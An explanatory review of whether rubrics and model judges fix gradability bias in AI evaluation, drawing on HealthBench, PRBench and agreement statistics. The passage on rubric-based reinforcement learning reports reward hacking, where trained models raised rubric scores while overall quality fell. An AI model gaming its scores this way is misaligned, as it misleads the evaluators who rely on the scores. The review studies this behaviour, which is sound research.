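# Do rubrics and model judges remove gradability bias in AI evaluation, or relocate it?

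## What is gradability bias, and how do rubrics and model judges work?

Researchers compare AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each response. The rule is simple when a task has one right answer. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, compare a number with the answer key of a math problem, or run code against prepared tests. No such program exists for a treatment plan, a market report or a letter of condolence. Gradability bias is the tendency to measure what is easy to grade instead of what matters. It can affect which tasks a benchmark includes, so that it has algebra problems but no letters, and which features of a response are scored, so that a letter earns marks for having a greeting and three paragraphs.

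If software sorts requests for legal advice by area of law, an evaluator can check the results against labels that lawyers gave the same requests. But there is no answer key for a court filing drafted by software, because competent lawyers would choose different strategies. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) use both examples in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, and argue that the legal tasks that are harder to evaluate also tend to be the ones that would change the profession most. They find that the same bias predates AI in the American bar exam. They say the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of legal subjects and too little to practical skill, which is far harder to measure in a standardised test.

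Convenience explains much of gradability bias. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out in its *Research Update* (2025) that software tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer, whereas it is hard to write a test for the quality of a program's documentation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that evaluators want to rerun benchmarks often and automatically, which confines them to clean tasks with a definite end. It calls this "searching under the streetlight". Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also lists "easy to grade" as an ingredient in the standard recipe for a reasoning benchmark.

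Habit then reinforces the preference for what is convenient to measure. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter works on AI-written texts for patients, where a correct sentence can still upset the reader. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter (2025) describes a circle in which few people build benchmarks for emotional sensitivity, so the field treats it as unimportant, and then fewer people want to build them.

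Easy grading is still useful because a shared, automatic test lets different groups compare systems on equal terms and repeat one another's measurements. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) grant this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, but argue that benchmarks miss a good deal. Their main worry is that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can raise the score without raising the underlying ability.

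*Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls tasks that are hard to mark "fuzzy" and gives two reasons for the difficulty. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to check. Rubrics and model judges address these two problems fairly directly. A rubric sets out the goal as a list of criteria, and a model judge (a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models) does the checking cheaply enough to repeat it thousands of times.

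### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of their use with language models, classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for several dimensions, such as accuracy and style. An atomic rubric breaks the standard into small yes-or-no statements, so the grader decides only whether the answer does something, not how well. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses the atomic form.

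To score with an atomic rubric, an expert or a language model first writes criteria for a particular task and attaches points to each. A presence criterion describes something the answer should contain and carries positive points. An absence criterion describes an error or unwanted element the answer should avoid, and often carries negative points. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, leaves the choice of criteria and weights to the user. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), an expensive model reads published examinations once and extracts the rubrics, and cheaper models then do all the marking. Lin's rubrics include the official answer where the examiners publish one, so the judge can compare a response with both the criteria and that answer.

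The model judge then receives the task, the answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion met or not met. *Autorubric* sends each criterion to the judge separately to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression of one aspect influences the marks for the others. It also requires a short written reason for each verdict and lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this one-at-a-time method with two that cover all the criteria in a single request. One returns a verdict on each criterion, and the other returns only the number of criteria met.

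The last step is arithmetic. Add the points of all the criteria that the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive points:

score = (points of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

Suppose that a patient writes to a chatbot about sudden chest pain, and that a physician has written five criteria for the reply.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
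|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance now | +10 | yes | 10 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 | no | 0 |
| Lists other symptoms of an emergency | +3 | yes | 3 |
| Uses plain words | +2 | no | 0 |
| Recommends a drug dose without asking about other medicines | −4 | yes | −4 |

The last line describes a mistake, so a reply that meets it loses 4 points. This reply earns 13 − 4 = 9 points out of a possible 20, a score of 0.45. A reply that made only the mistake would score −4 ÷ 20 = −0.2, but *Autorubric*, like most such schemes, raises negative scores to zero.

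Other benchmarks calculate the score differently. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, has human annotators weight each criterion by importance and uses no penalties. The score is the weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight. Without the drug line, the chest-pain reply would score 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 under that rule. Many rubric judges don't use weights, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). They count each of K criteria as 1/K, with every criterion phrased so that "yes" is the good result. The drug line would then read "does not recommend a dose without asking", and the reply would fail it and score 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40, the third different score for the same reply and the same verdicts.

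### Judging without a rubric

In rubric-free judging, a human or a model gives an overall verdict on an answer without a list of criteria. *Benchmarking real work* gives the example of asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept a change written by an AI system. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers, and with enough such choices, statistical methods can rank many systems. Both formats leave the criteria unstated, so the judge can consider qualities that nobody thought to list, but the evaluator has no record of which qualities decided the verdict.

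### Measuring whether graders agree

Open-ended work has no answer key, so evaluators usually test a model judge by comparing its marks with those of human experts. The crudest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of identical marks, which can be very misleading when one mark is much more common than the other. If an expert finds 80 of 100 criteria met, a useless judge that marks everything as met agrees with the expert 80% of the time.

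Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark, and computes

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

For the useless judge, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second judge marks 70 of the expert's 80 "met" criteria as met and 15 of the other 20 as not met. Raw agreement is only slightly higher, at 85%, but chance agreement falls to 0.65 because this judge marks 75 of the 100 criteria as met. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value below 0 means the graders agree less often than expected by chance.

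Macro F1 addresses the same problem differently. It first computes an F1 value for each of the two marks. For "met", F1 combines the fraction of the judge's "met" marks that the expert agrees with and the fraction of the expert's "met" marks that the judge also gave. F1 for "not met" works the same way. Macro F1 is the average of the two values, so the rarer mark counts as much as the common one. The useless judge gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.44. The better judge's macro F1 is about 0.78.

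Kappa and macro F1 measure how well graders apply criteria, not whether the criteria were well chosen. Two graders may agree perfectly that a letter of condolence has a greeting, even if that is a poor criterion for judging the letter. Chen and colleagues point out that a rubric can show high agreement among annotators and a consistent judge while its scores are unrelated to the outcomes the rubric was meant to serve.

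### Where the bias can survive

Gradability bias has four places to enter a rubric score, and a repair at one of them leaves the others as they were.

**Choosing tasks.** The most obvious effect of rubrics and model judges is that evaluators can now include tasks that have no answer key. But *Benchmarking real work* acknowledges that strategy documents and exploratory research are hard to grade, either with automated rubrics or quickly by hand, so a collection of rubric-scored tasks may still favour work whose requirements can be spelled out in advance. Evaluators can also grade the same tasks in different ways. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, for human experts to grade, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note that people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model.

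**Writing criteria.** An evaluator who includes the letter of condolence in the benchmark still has to decide what earns points. Advice on writing rubrics favours criteria that a grader can verify. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) criticises a rubric that gives 10 points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed", and suggests anchors such as checklists, word counts, required sections and decision rules. One of its sample rules counts a text as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. The advice is sound if the aim is consistent marking, since two graders will seldom mean the same thing by "clear". But a muddled text can meet this rule, and a clear text that needs no example can fail it. The guide does accept a somewhat subjective criterion if examples show what the word means, so the pressure towards countable features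 is strong but not absolute.

Even if a rubric asks for a warm tone, the judge must be able to recognise one. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* observes that tone and helpfulness are inherently harder to judge reliably than format or length. If a judge marks nearly every letter as warm, the tone criterion adds the same points to all of them, and the ranking depends on whatever the judge can tell apart. Gradability bias then returns even though the rubric looks balanced. Giving less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure about would make scores steadier, but would probably also shift weight from tone to format. Chen and colleagues report a further concern from the literature, that a list of criteria directs judges' attention to its items and lets them ignore everything else.

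Adding up scores can produce a poor total even when the criteria are well chosen and the verdicts are correct. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) criticises the common practice of equal weights, which gives minor and overlapping criteria the same influence as essential ones. It proposes having a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time and deriving the weights from those comparisons. Unequal weights don't fully solve the problem, because features that are easy to list tend to fill many lines of a rubric, while a matter of judgment may fill only one. Ten lines worth 2 points each outweigh a single line worth 10. Additive scoring also lets a reply make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. A reply to the patient with chest pain that asked how long the pain had lasted, listed the symptoms, used plain words and never mentioned an ambulance would score 10 ÷ 20 =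 0.50, higher than the 0.45 scored by the reply that did send for an ambulance.

### What would count as "removed" or "relocated"

The bias would be gone if rubric scores tracked the quality of open-ended work about as well on features that are hard to grade as on easy ones. Experts who read whole answers without seeing the rubric should then tend to prefer the answers it scores higher, even among answers of similar length that cover a similar number of points. This agreement should also hold after developers train a system on rubric scores, and the system should improve both on criteria left out of training and in the experts' overall judgment.

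If rubrics and model judges relocated the bias, the benchmark would contain medical advice and essays instead of multiple-choice questions. Scores would rise with the qualities a rubric can list and a judge can check, while experts reading the whole answers would see little improvement or a decline. The score would still miss qualities that an answer key could not capture, such as tact or a sense of what to leave out. High agreement between a model judge and experts on single criteria could not rule this out, because it tests only how well the judge applies the criteria.

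Rubrics may also fall between removing the bias and relocating it, capturing more of the quality than an answer key could but still missing some of it in a consistent direction. How much they miss may well differ between medicine, research and prose. Expert verdicts are an imperfect standard too, since experts disagree and may themselves prefer a long, fluent answer to a short good one. If two physicians can't agree which of a reply's faults is serious, a gap between their verdicts and the rubric score is weak evidence of either removal or relocation.

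## What did rubrics and model judges make measurable?

Multiple-choice questions, often from doctors' exams, were long a common way to test medical AI. By 2025, models were scoring close to 100% on them, so the tests could no longer show which model was better. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates AI, makes this point in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. He welcomes HealthBench because it tests tasks that patients and clinicians bring to a chatbot.

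### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, in 49 languages and across 26 medical specialties. The system under test writes a reply, and a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks it against criteria that physicians wrote. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart to the benchmark. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction-following and attention to context. Each carries between −10 and +10 points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), which add up to a score as in the chest-pain example.

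HealthBench distinguished between models that exam questions could no longer tell apart. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 at release, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. The benchmark's conversations also differ from exam material. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) found that the conditions they mention most often are allergic reactions and dehydration, which suits a test of what worried people type into a chatbot. Liu and Liu also note that most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of subject that real patients produce.

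OpenAI also had physicians write replies, to give the scores a human reference point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working alone scored lowest in the first comparison, which used models from September 2024. Physicians who edited those models' replies improved them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians without human help.

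The physicians' scores are weak evidence of how well they advise patients. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. Writing a reply to a patient is also a different task from listing what an ideal reply would contain. The models may have given better advice or covered more of the list, and we can't tell which from the physician baseline.

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's marking against that of physicians and released the data. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 marks by 186 physicians, each giving one physician's judgment of whether a reply met a criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these marks. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement among physicians.

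That is a real achievement, because a judge that marked everything as met would match 77% of the physicians' marks but score only about 0.44. Still, the data cover just 34 of the criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which recur across many conversations. The grader could do worse on the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation, or better on those that name one plain fact.

Newer judges are not clearly better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran five recent judges on a sample of the HealthBench marks. Two were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The judges agreed with the majority of physicians on 70% to 80% of the marks.

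### Law and finance

The same approach works outside medicine, at least by the same test. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The tasks come from the professionals' own work and their clients' questions, and each has between 10 and 30 criteria. Before choosing a criterion's weight, the writer rates how serious it is on six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental". One absence criterion takes points off a reply that discusses a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question.

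The best models scored 0.39 on the harder finance tasks and 0.37 on the harder legal ones. Because every criterion belongs to a category, Akyürek and colleagues could also see where models lost points. Models did better at following instructions and being useful in practice than at being correct or showing how they reached a conclusion, a difference that a single right-or-wrong mark per question would have hidden.

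Two experts and several models being considered as judges marked replies to 101 tasks. The table gives each model's average agreement with the two experts, and the last row shows how well the experts agreed with each other.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

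Two of the three models agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did, and Akyürek and colleagues picked o4-mini because it cost less. A kappa near 0.6 means the experts often disagreed with each other, so matching them is a fairly modest standard for a judge.

Other benchmarks report similar figures. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, the model judge agreed with three legal experts at an average kappa of 0.589 on answers to 50 tasks. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and a panel of three language models marked 4,052 criterion-report pairs. The models agreed with the analysts at an average kappa of 0.694, higher than the analysts' 0.622 with one another.

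Part of this agreement comes from how the benchmark designers choose criteria. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to be true or false, and to be one where most readers would agree whether a reply satisfies it. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and software checked the criteria against the rules. This screening is sensible, but it removes many disputable criteria before anyone measures how well the experts agree. A kappa of 0.6 on the remaining criteria therefore doesn't measure how well graders judge legal advice in general.

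### Yes-or-no questions and rating scales

In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), Google researchers compared the two usual ways of asking a grader about quality. One is a Likert scale, on which the grader rates an answer from, say, 1 to 5, and the other is an atomic rubric of yes-or-no questions. The test used questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity.

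Graders agreed with each other significantly more when they answered yes-or-no questions than when they rated answers on a Likert scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. Answering the full set of questions took human graders too long, so the researchers had a model pick out the questions relevant to each answer. The model was right only 77% of the time, but agreement stayed as high as with the full set, and grading was faster than with the Likert scale.

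The researchers also tested whether scores would drop when the answers got worse. A model answered health questions twice for 141 people with metabolic conditions, first with each person's full health data, then with key test results removed and an instruction not to use personal data. An automatic grader using yes-or-no questions consistently scored the second answers lower. The gap was smaller and less consistent with the Likert scale.

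This is good evidence that narrow questions make graders more consistent and can detect a real loss of quality. But the researchers made the answers worse by removing specific facts, and a missing fact is probably the fault that yes-or-no questions catch best. An answer that used all the person's data but drew a foolish conclusion would have been a harder test. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer gradations of a rating scale are useful in some situations.

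### Does the judge need to be a strong model?

In August 2026, Lin tested whether applying a fixed rubric requires an expensive model, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then marked all the answers three times. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers to check the ends of the scale. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

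The choice of judge hardly affected scores on these exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the marks GPT-5.6 Luna earned for its own answers by 0.143 of full marks, but it changed the marks a judge gave by no more than 0.006. Stronger judges from the same two companies gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones.

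Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions to find out why. When Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answer, the intraclass correlation barely moved, from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin removed the official answer as well, it fell to 0.628, scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and reasoning effort began to matter. The questions that kept their spread of marks were ones a judge could solve itself, such as a mathematics problem.

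The cheap judges were therefore reliable almost entirely because they could compare each answer with the official one. This limits what the result can show about gradability bias, since open-ended work usually lacks an answer key. A criterion can serve as a small answer key if it states the fact the grader should look for, and PRBench requires each criterion to contain everything a grader needs. Lin's experiment gives no reason to expect that a cheap judge could also apply a criterion that requires taste or judgment.

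The six sets of essays scored within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had, even a 26-level rubric. Either the models wrote equally good essays or the judges couldn't tell good prose from mediocre prose. Lin had no human markers, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right, or whether a human examiner would have given any of the answers the same marks.

### Reliable marking and valid criteria

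All the figures so far concern reliability, meaning whether different graders give the same answer the same mark. They don't measure whether a criterion is valid, meaning that meeting it makes an answer better for the purpose the score is meant to serve. The criterion about the greeting in the letter of condolence could be invalid even if the graders always agreed on whether a letter met it.

Benchmark designers have checked validity much less than reliability. PRBench has the most direct check. An independent expert accepted or rejected each criterion in the finished rubrics, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of them. Reviewers can spot wrong criteria this way, but missing ones are harder to notice because the reviewers start from someone else's list.

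*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench more sharply, arguing that its criteria have no formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence, which ranks findings by how well studies support them. It also objects that nothing explains why some criteria are worth more points than others. The researchers have an interest in this criticism because they offer a rival benchmark that generates criteria from clinical guidelines. This would tie the criteria to published evidence, although guidelines are probably more useful for deciding which drug to give than how to break bad news.

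Efforts to make marking more reliable can harm validity. *FinResearchBench II* treats unanimity among its three model judges as a sign that a criterion is worth keeping. The models disagreed on 616 of the 4,052 items. The analysts also disagreed on 371 of those, which suggests that those criteria were unclear, but all three analysts gave the same mark on the other 245. Filtering by model agreement can therefore discard criteria that experts apply consistently, leaving a rubric weighted towards what models can grade.

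*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested whether a clearer rubric brings model judges closer to humans or only closer to one another. It used three datasets that already had human scores: expert ratings of news summaries (SummEval), physician marks from HealthBench, and ratings of short conversational replies (USR). Five judges from three companies first marked a small part of each dataset. Another model then rewrote the rubric clauses the judges tended to disagree about to make them clearer. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from the rest. The judges then marked the remaining items with each version of the rubric. Human scores played no part in choosing or rewriting the clauses.

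On the news summaries, the judges agreed with one another more after the contested clauses became clearer. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two graders, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. With the randomly chosen rewrites, it was 0.572. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders rank the items identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Tau went from 0.501 to 0.494 with the clearer clauses. It was slightly higher with the random rewrites, at 0.516, but that difference could be due to chance.

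Han and Kim plausibly suggest that this happens because an unclear clause can have several readings, and a model that rewrites it without seeing human scores has to guess which one the experts meant. If it guesses wrong, all the judges adopt the same wrong reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should say.

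On the other two datasets, no effect met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. They had rewritten only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the items, so there was little room for a change to appear. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the criteria were Anthropic models. The experiment shows that agreement among judges can rise noticeably without a visible gain in agreement with human experts, though it doesn't rule out a small gain or loss.

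During preliminary checks, Han and Kim found a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Two judges marked a reply consisting entirely of questions as meeting it. One of them correctly explained that the reply failed, then gave the opposite verdict. Wording the criterion more clearly would probably make the marking more reliable and more accurate.

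*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests that the gap between model judges and people depends on what the rubric asks about. Five model judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. On how well the answer did the task, agreement between models and people was 88% of the agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66%. We would expect this pattern if rubrics and model judges widen what can be measured, but unevenly.

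Using several judges doesn't fix this if they share the same blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch compared model judges on seven sets of answers that people had rated, mostly on graded levels. The judges agreed with one another more than with the people on every set. When one of the decision models was confident and wrong, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Noisy human ratings, or a shared tendency among the models to mark low, could explain some of the gap between judges and people. Even so, three model judges that agree provide much less evidence than three independent opinions would.

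## Which qualities get written into rubrics, and which are left out?

A judge can only mark the criteria it receives, so the author of a rubric decides what the score can reflect. Criteria for what a reply should contain are much easier to write than criteria for what it should avoid. A physician preparing a rubric for the patient with chest pain can quickly list what a good reply contains, such as the advice to call an ambulance and the other warning signs. The physician can't list every way a reply could go wrong. It could recommend the wrong drug, give another country's emergency number, cite a study that doesn't exist, put the advice after six paragraphs on heart anatomy, or end with a reassuring sentence that persuades the patient to wait.

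The physician could cover all of these with one criterion, such as "contains nothing false or misleading". The judge would then have to check every statement in the reply without a specific error to look for. A criterion about one specific mistake is easier to mark, but it catches only that mistake, which its author had to foresee. One HealthBench criterion, for example, applies when a reply lists a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal methods.

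In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric criteria by what each one checks. The criteria were written for 500 prompts and came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics. Criteria that check whether something is present in a response carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

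| What the criterion checks | Type | RubricHub, % of weight | HealthBench, % of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a particular fact | presence | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Lists several items, such as three symptoms | presence | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Follows a style, such as plain language | presence | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Includes a safety warning, such as "see a doctor" | presence | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Mentions a topic | presence | 3.3 | 4.7 |
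| Avoids a particular unwanted element | absence | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| Contains no errors | absence | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Uncategorised | | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The sorting is rough. For example, the model classified one HealthBench criterion as asking for a list of items, although it asks for an explanation of how a skin condition resembles others. The split between presence and absence criteria also depends partly on wording, since a requirement for jargon-free language counts as a presence criterion but could equally be written as a ban on jargon. Still, if every style criterion in RubricHub were counted as an absence criterion, presence criteria would keep about 79% of the weight, so the imbalance is too large to be a product of the sorting.

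It is harder to say why HealthBench is more balanced. Physicians may put more emphasis on harm than a language model does, but OpenAI's format also encourages criteria with negative points, while RubricHub's criteria have only positive ones. It probably also matters that RubricHub's software generates rubrics from reference answers, since a good answer doesn't show which errors were avoided or what an expert chose to leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance helps explain why models they trained on such rubrics received higher rubric scores but worse overall verdicts.

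### Can a list of criteria be complete?

Teachers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the education researcher Royce Sadler argued against relying on fixed lists of criteria. Teachers who grade an essay as a whole and then criterion by criterion can find that the two results disagree. An essay that strikes them as brilliant may not be outstanding on every criterion, and one that does well on each may be mediocre as a whole. Adding a criterion for whatever the list left out doesn't solve the problem, because the next unusual essay will require another.

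Sadler called such standards latent in a 1989 article. A competent grader holds many of them but thinks of each one only when a piece of work departs from what the grader expects. Nobody writing a rubric for the condolence letter would think to forbid mentioning money the dead person owed, but any reader would mark down a letter that mentioned it.

The usual reply is that unstated criteria are unfair and unreliable. A student who loses marks for breaking an unannounced rule had no chance to follow it and can hardly appeal. Two graders may also hold different unstated standards, and neither can check the other's. Sadler agreed that students should understand the standards, but thought they would learn them better through practice in judging real work than by reading a list.

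Fairness matters less for an AI system under test than for a student, though its developers still want to know why it lost points. The reliability objection applies fully to AI systems, and Metwally and McDuff's results with yes-or-no questions support it. But consistent marking doesn't make a list of criteria complete, so Sadler's argument still holds.

Chen and colleagues also describe a mathematical version of the argument, a 2025 proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any fixed and finite set of criteria, there is some true standard of quality with which the rubric's scores have no correlation. For example, a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria gives scores that depend only on those five answers. If quality depends instead on a sixth, unrelated feature, the scores carry no information about quality. This is a worst case, since the proof shows that such a standard exists, not that physicians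 or lawyers use it. The proof also concerns one list of criteria applied to many tasks, so it is a weaker objection to HealthBench, where most criteria are specific to a single conversation.

### How good are rubrics that models write?

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to write the criteria. Chen and colleagues, citing *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), report that such rubrics drift towards surface features, such as format and length, and neglect requirements that the task implies but doesn't state, such as whether a plan is feasible or safe. *RubricBench* is a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers. According to *Rubricon* (2026), which tests generated rubrics on the same pairs, the pairs come from existing datasets and each has a human verdict on which answer is better. Experts added a rubric of yes-or-no criteria to every pair.

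Zhang and colleagues found a substantial gap between the rubrics that experts wrote and those that even the best models wrote. Chen and colleagues report that replacing a model's rubric with the human one improved a judge's accuracy by 27% on average, and that giving the models more computation did not close the gap. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected hard cases in which surface features mislead, and a rubric that counts headings will do worst on those. The human rubrics are also likely to miss qualities that nobody asked for, because the experts derived them strictly from the instructions.

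*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the experts' criteria for HealthBench and RubricBench questions also appeared in model-written rubrics. The share was between 41% and 57%, depending on how the model built the rubric and which judge did the matching. These are loose estimates, because the judges differed by about ten points or more on the same rubrics. The experts' lists were also incomplete, as Sadler would have expected, since the model-written rubrics contained some valid criteria that the experts had not listed.

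A poor rubric can make a model judge less accurate than having no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time. With a rubric it had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, which is worse than chance. With a rubric it had written after reading sample answers, its accuracy was 66.8%.

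Chen and colleagues conclude that rubrics below a certain quality are harmful. Qian and colleagues, using other models, found more mixed results. Rubrics written from the question alone lowered accuracy on three of their six benchmarks, including JudgeBench, where it fell from 63.1% to 58.6%. They raised accuracy on the other three, including a set of difficult chat answers, where it rose from 58.1% to 64.5%. Writing a rubric in advance may be particularly risky for questions with a right answer, since the writer has to know the answer to write a useful criterion.

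A rubric's contents also depend on which model writes it. *GER-Eval* (Siro et al., 2026, cited in Chen et al.) found that a single model writes fairly consistent rubrics, but that different models' rubrics vary widely.

### When does a checklist help a judge?

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether a judge needs a checklist. GPT-4o wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions by six methods, such as being asked for more specific questions or revising its first attempt. Eight judges, from small open models to GPT-4o itself, then evaluated answers that people had already rated. They chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs in one test, and scored 250 answers from 1 to 5 in the other.

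The researchers suspected that checklists help mainly when a judge is unsure, so they had each judge mark every item ten times without a checklist, then used one only where the verdicts were inconsistent. They compared this with always using a checklist and never using one.

Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges compared pairs of answers, and in none when they scored single answers. No method of writing checklists was best in every case. In the pairwise comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, which favours using some checklist.

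The result for single answers is weak evidence against checklists. With only 250 answers, the test could easily miss a modest benefit, and the human scores were unreliable. Three specialists in language processing rated the answers, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, which limits how closely any judge could agree with them. Their disagreement also supports the reply to Sadler, since they gave overall scores and evidently applied different standards.

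Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at which checklist questions went with higher human scores. Many questions that had little relation to the scores still matched criteria that people had written. The researchers take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent, and the low correlations make that plausible. But a reasonable criterion can also have little influence on whether a reader thinks the whole answer is good, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

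### Can a rubric be repaired?

Shen and colleagues try to repair rubrics by splitting criteria, a method they call recursive decomposition. They reason that a criterion satisfied by most answers can't tell those answers apart. A model reads the question and eight sample answers and writes a first rubric. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones and checks those the same way. It discards duplicates and any criterion on which a weak model's answers beat a strong model's. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

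With these rubrics and weights that reduce double-counting, GPT-4o reached 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench. That is 17.7 points better than without a rubric, but only 6.5 points better than with a rubric written in one go after reading sample answers. On a larger set of 10,200 human preferences, accuracy rose from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7%. One weakness is that the rule for discarding criteria relies on the strong model's answers being better. If they are also longer or more polished, the rule would probably keep a criterion that rewards length or polish.

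Qian and colleagues first asked a model to write criteria that were valid, that separated good answers from bad ones, and that different judges would mark alike. Average accuracy on 750 pairs from RubricBench rose only from 48.1% to 48.4%. They then calibrated the criteria on real answers by trying out candidates on six answers of strong, medium and weak quality and keeping those that separated the answers best and produced the most consistent marks.

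Calibration selected steadier and more discriminating criteria, but 17.84% of them failed a check of whether they suited the task. Gradability bias would produce this result, because the selection favoured criteria that are easy to apply consistently, whether or not they matter. When Qian and colleagues removed unsuitable criteria before calibrating, calibration selected no invalid ones and accuracy rose to 49.9%, still no better than guessing on these hard pairs. Their complete method, which also divides each question into a tree of narrower criteria, beat a judge without a rubric by between 1 and 10 points on all six benchmarks in their main comparison.

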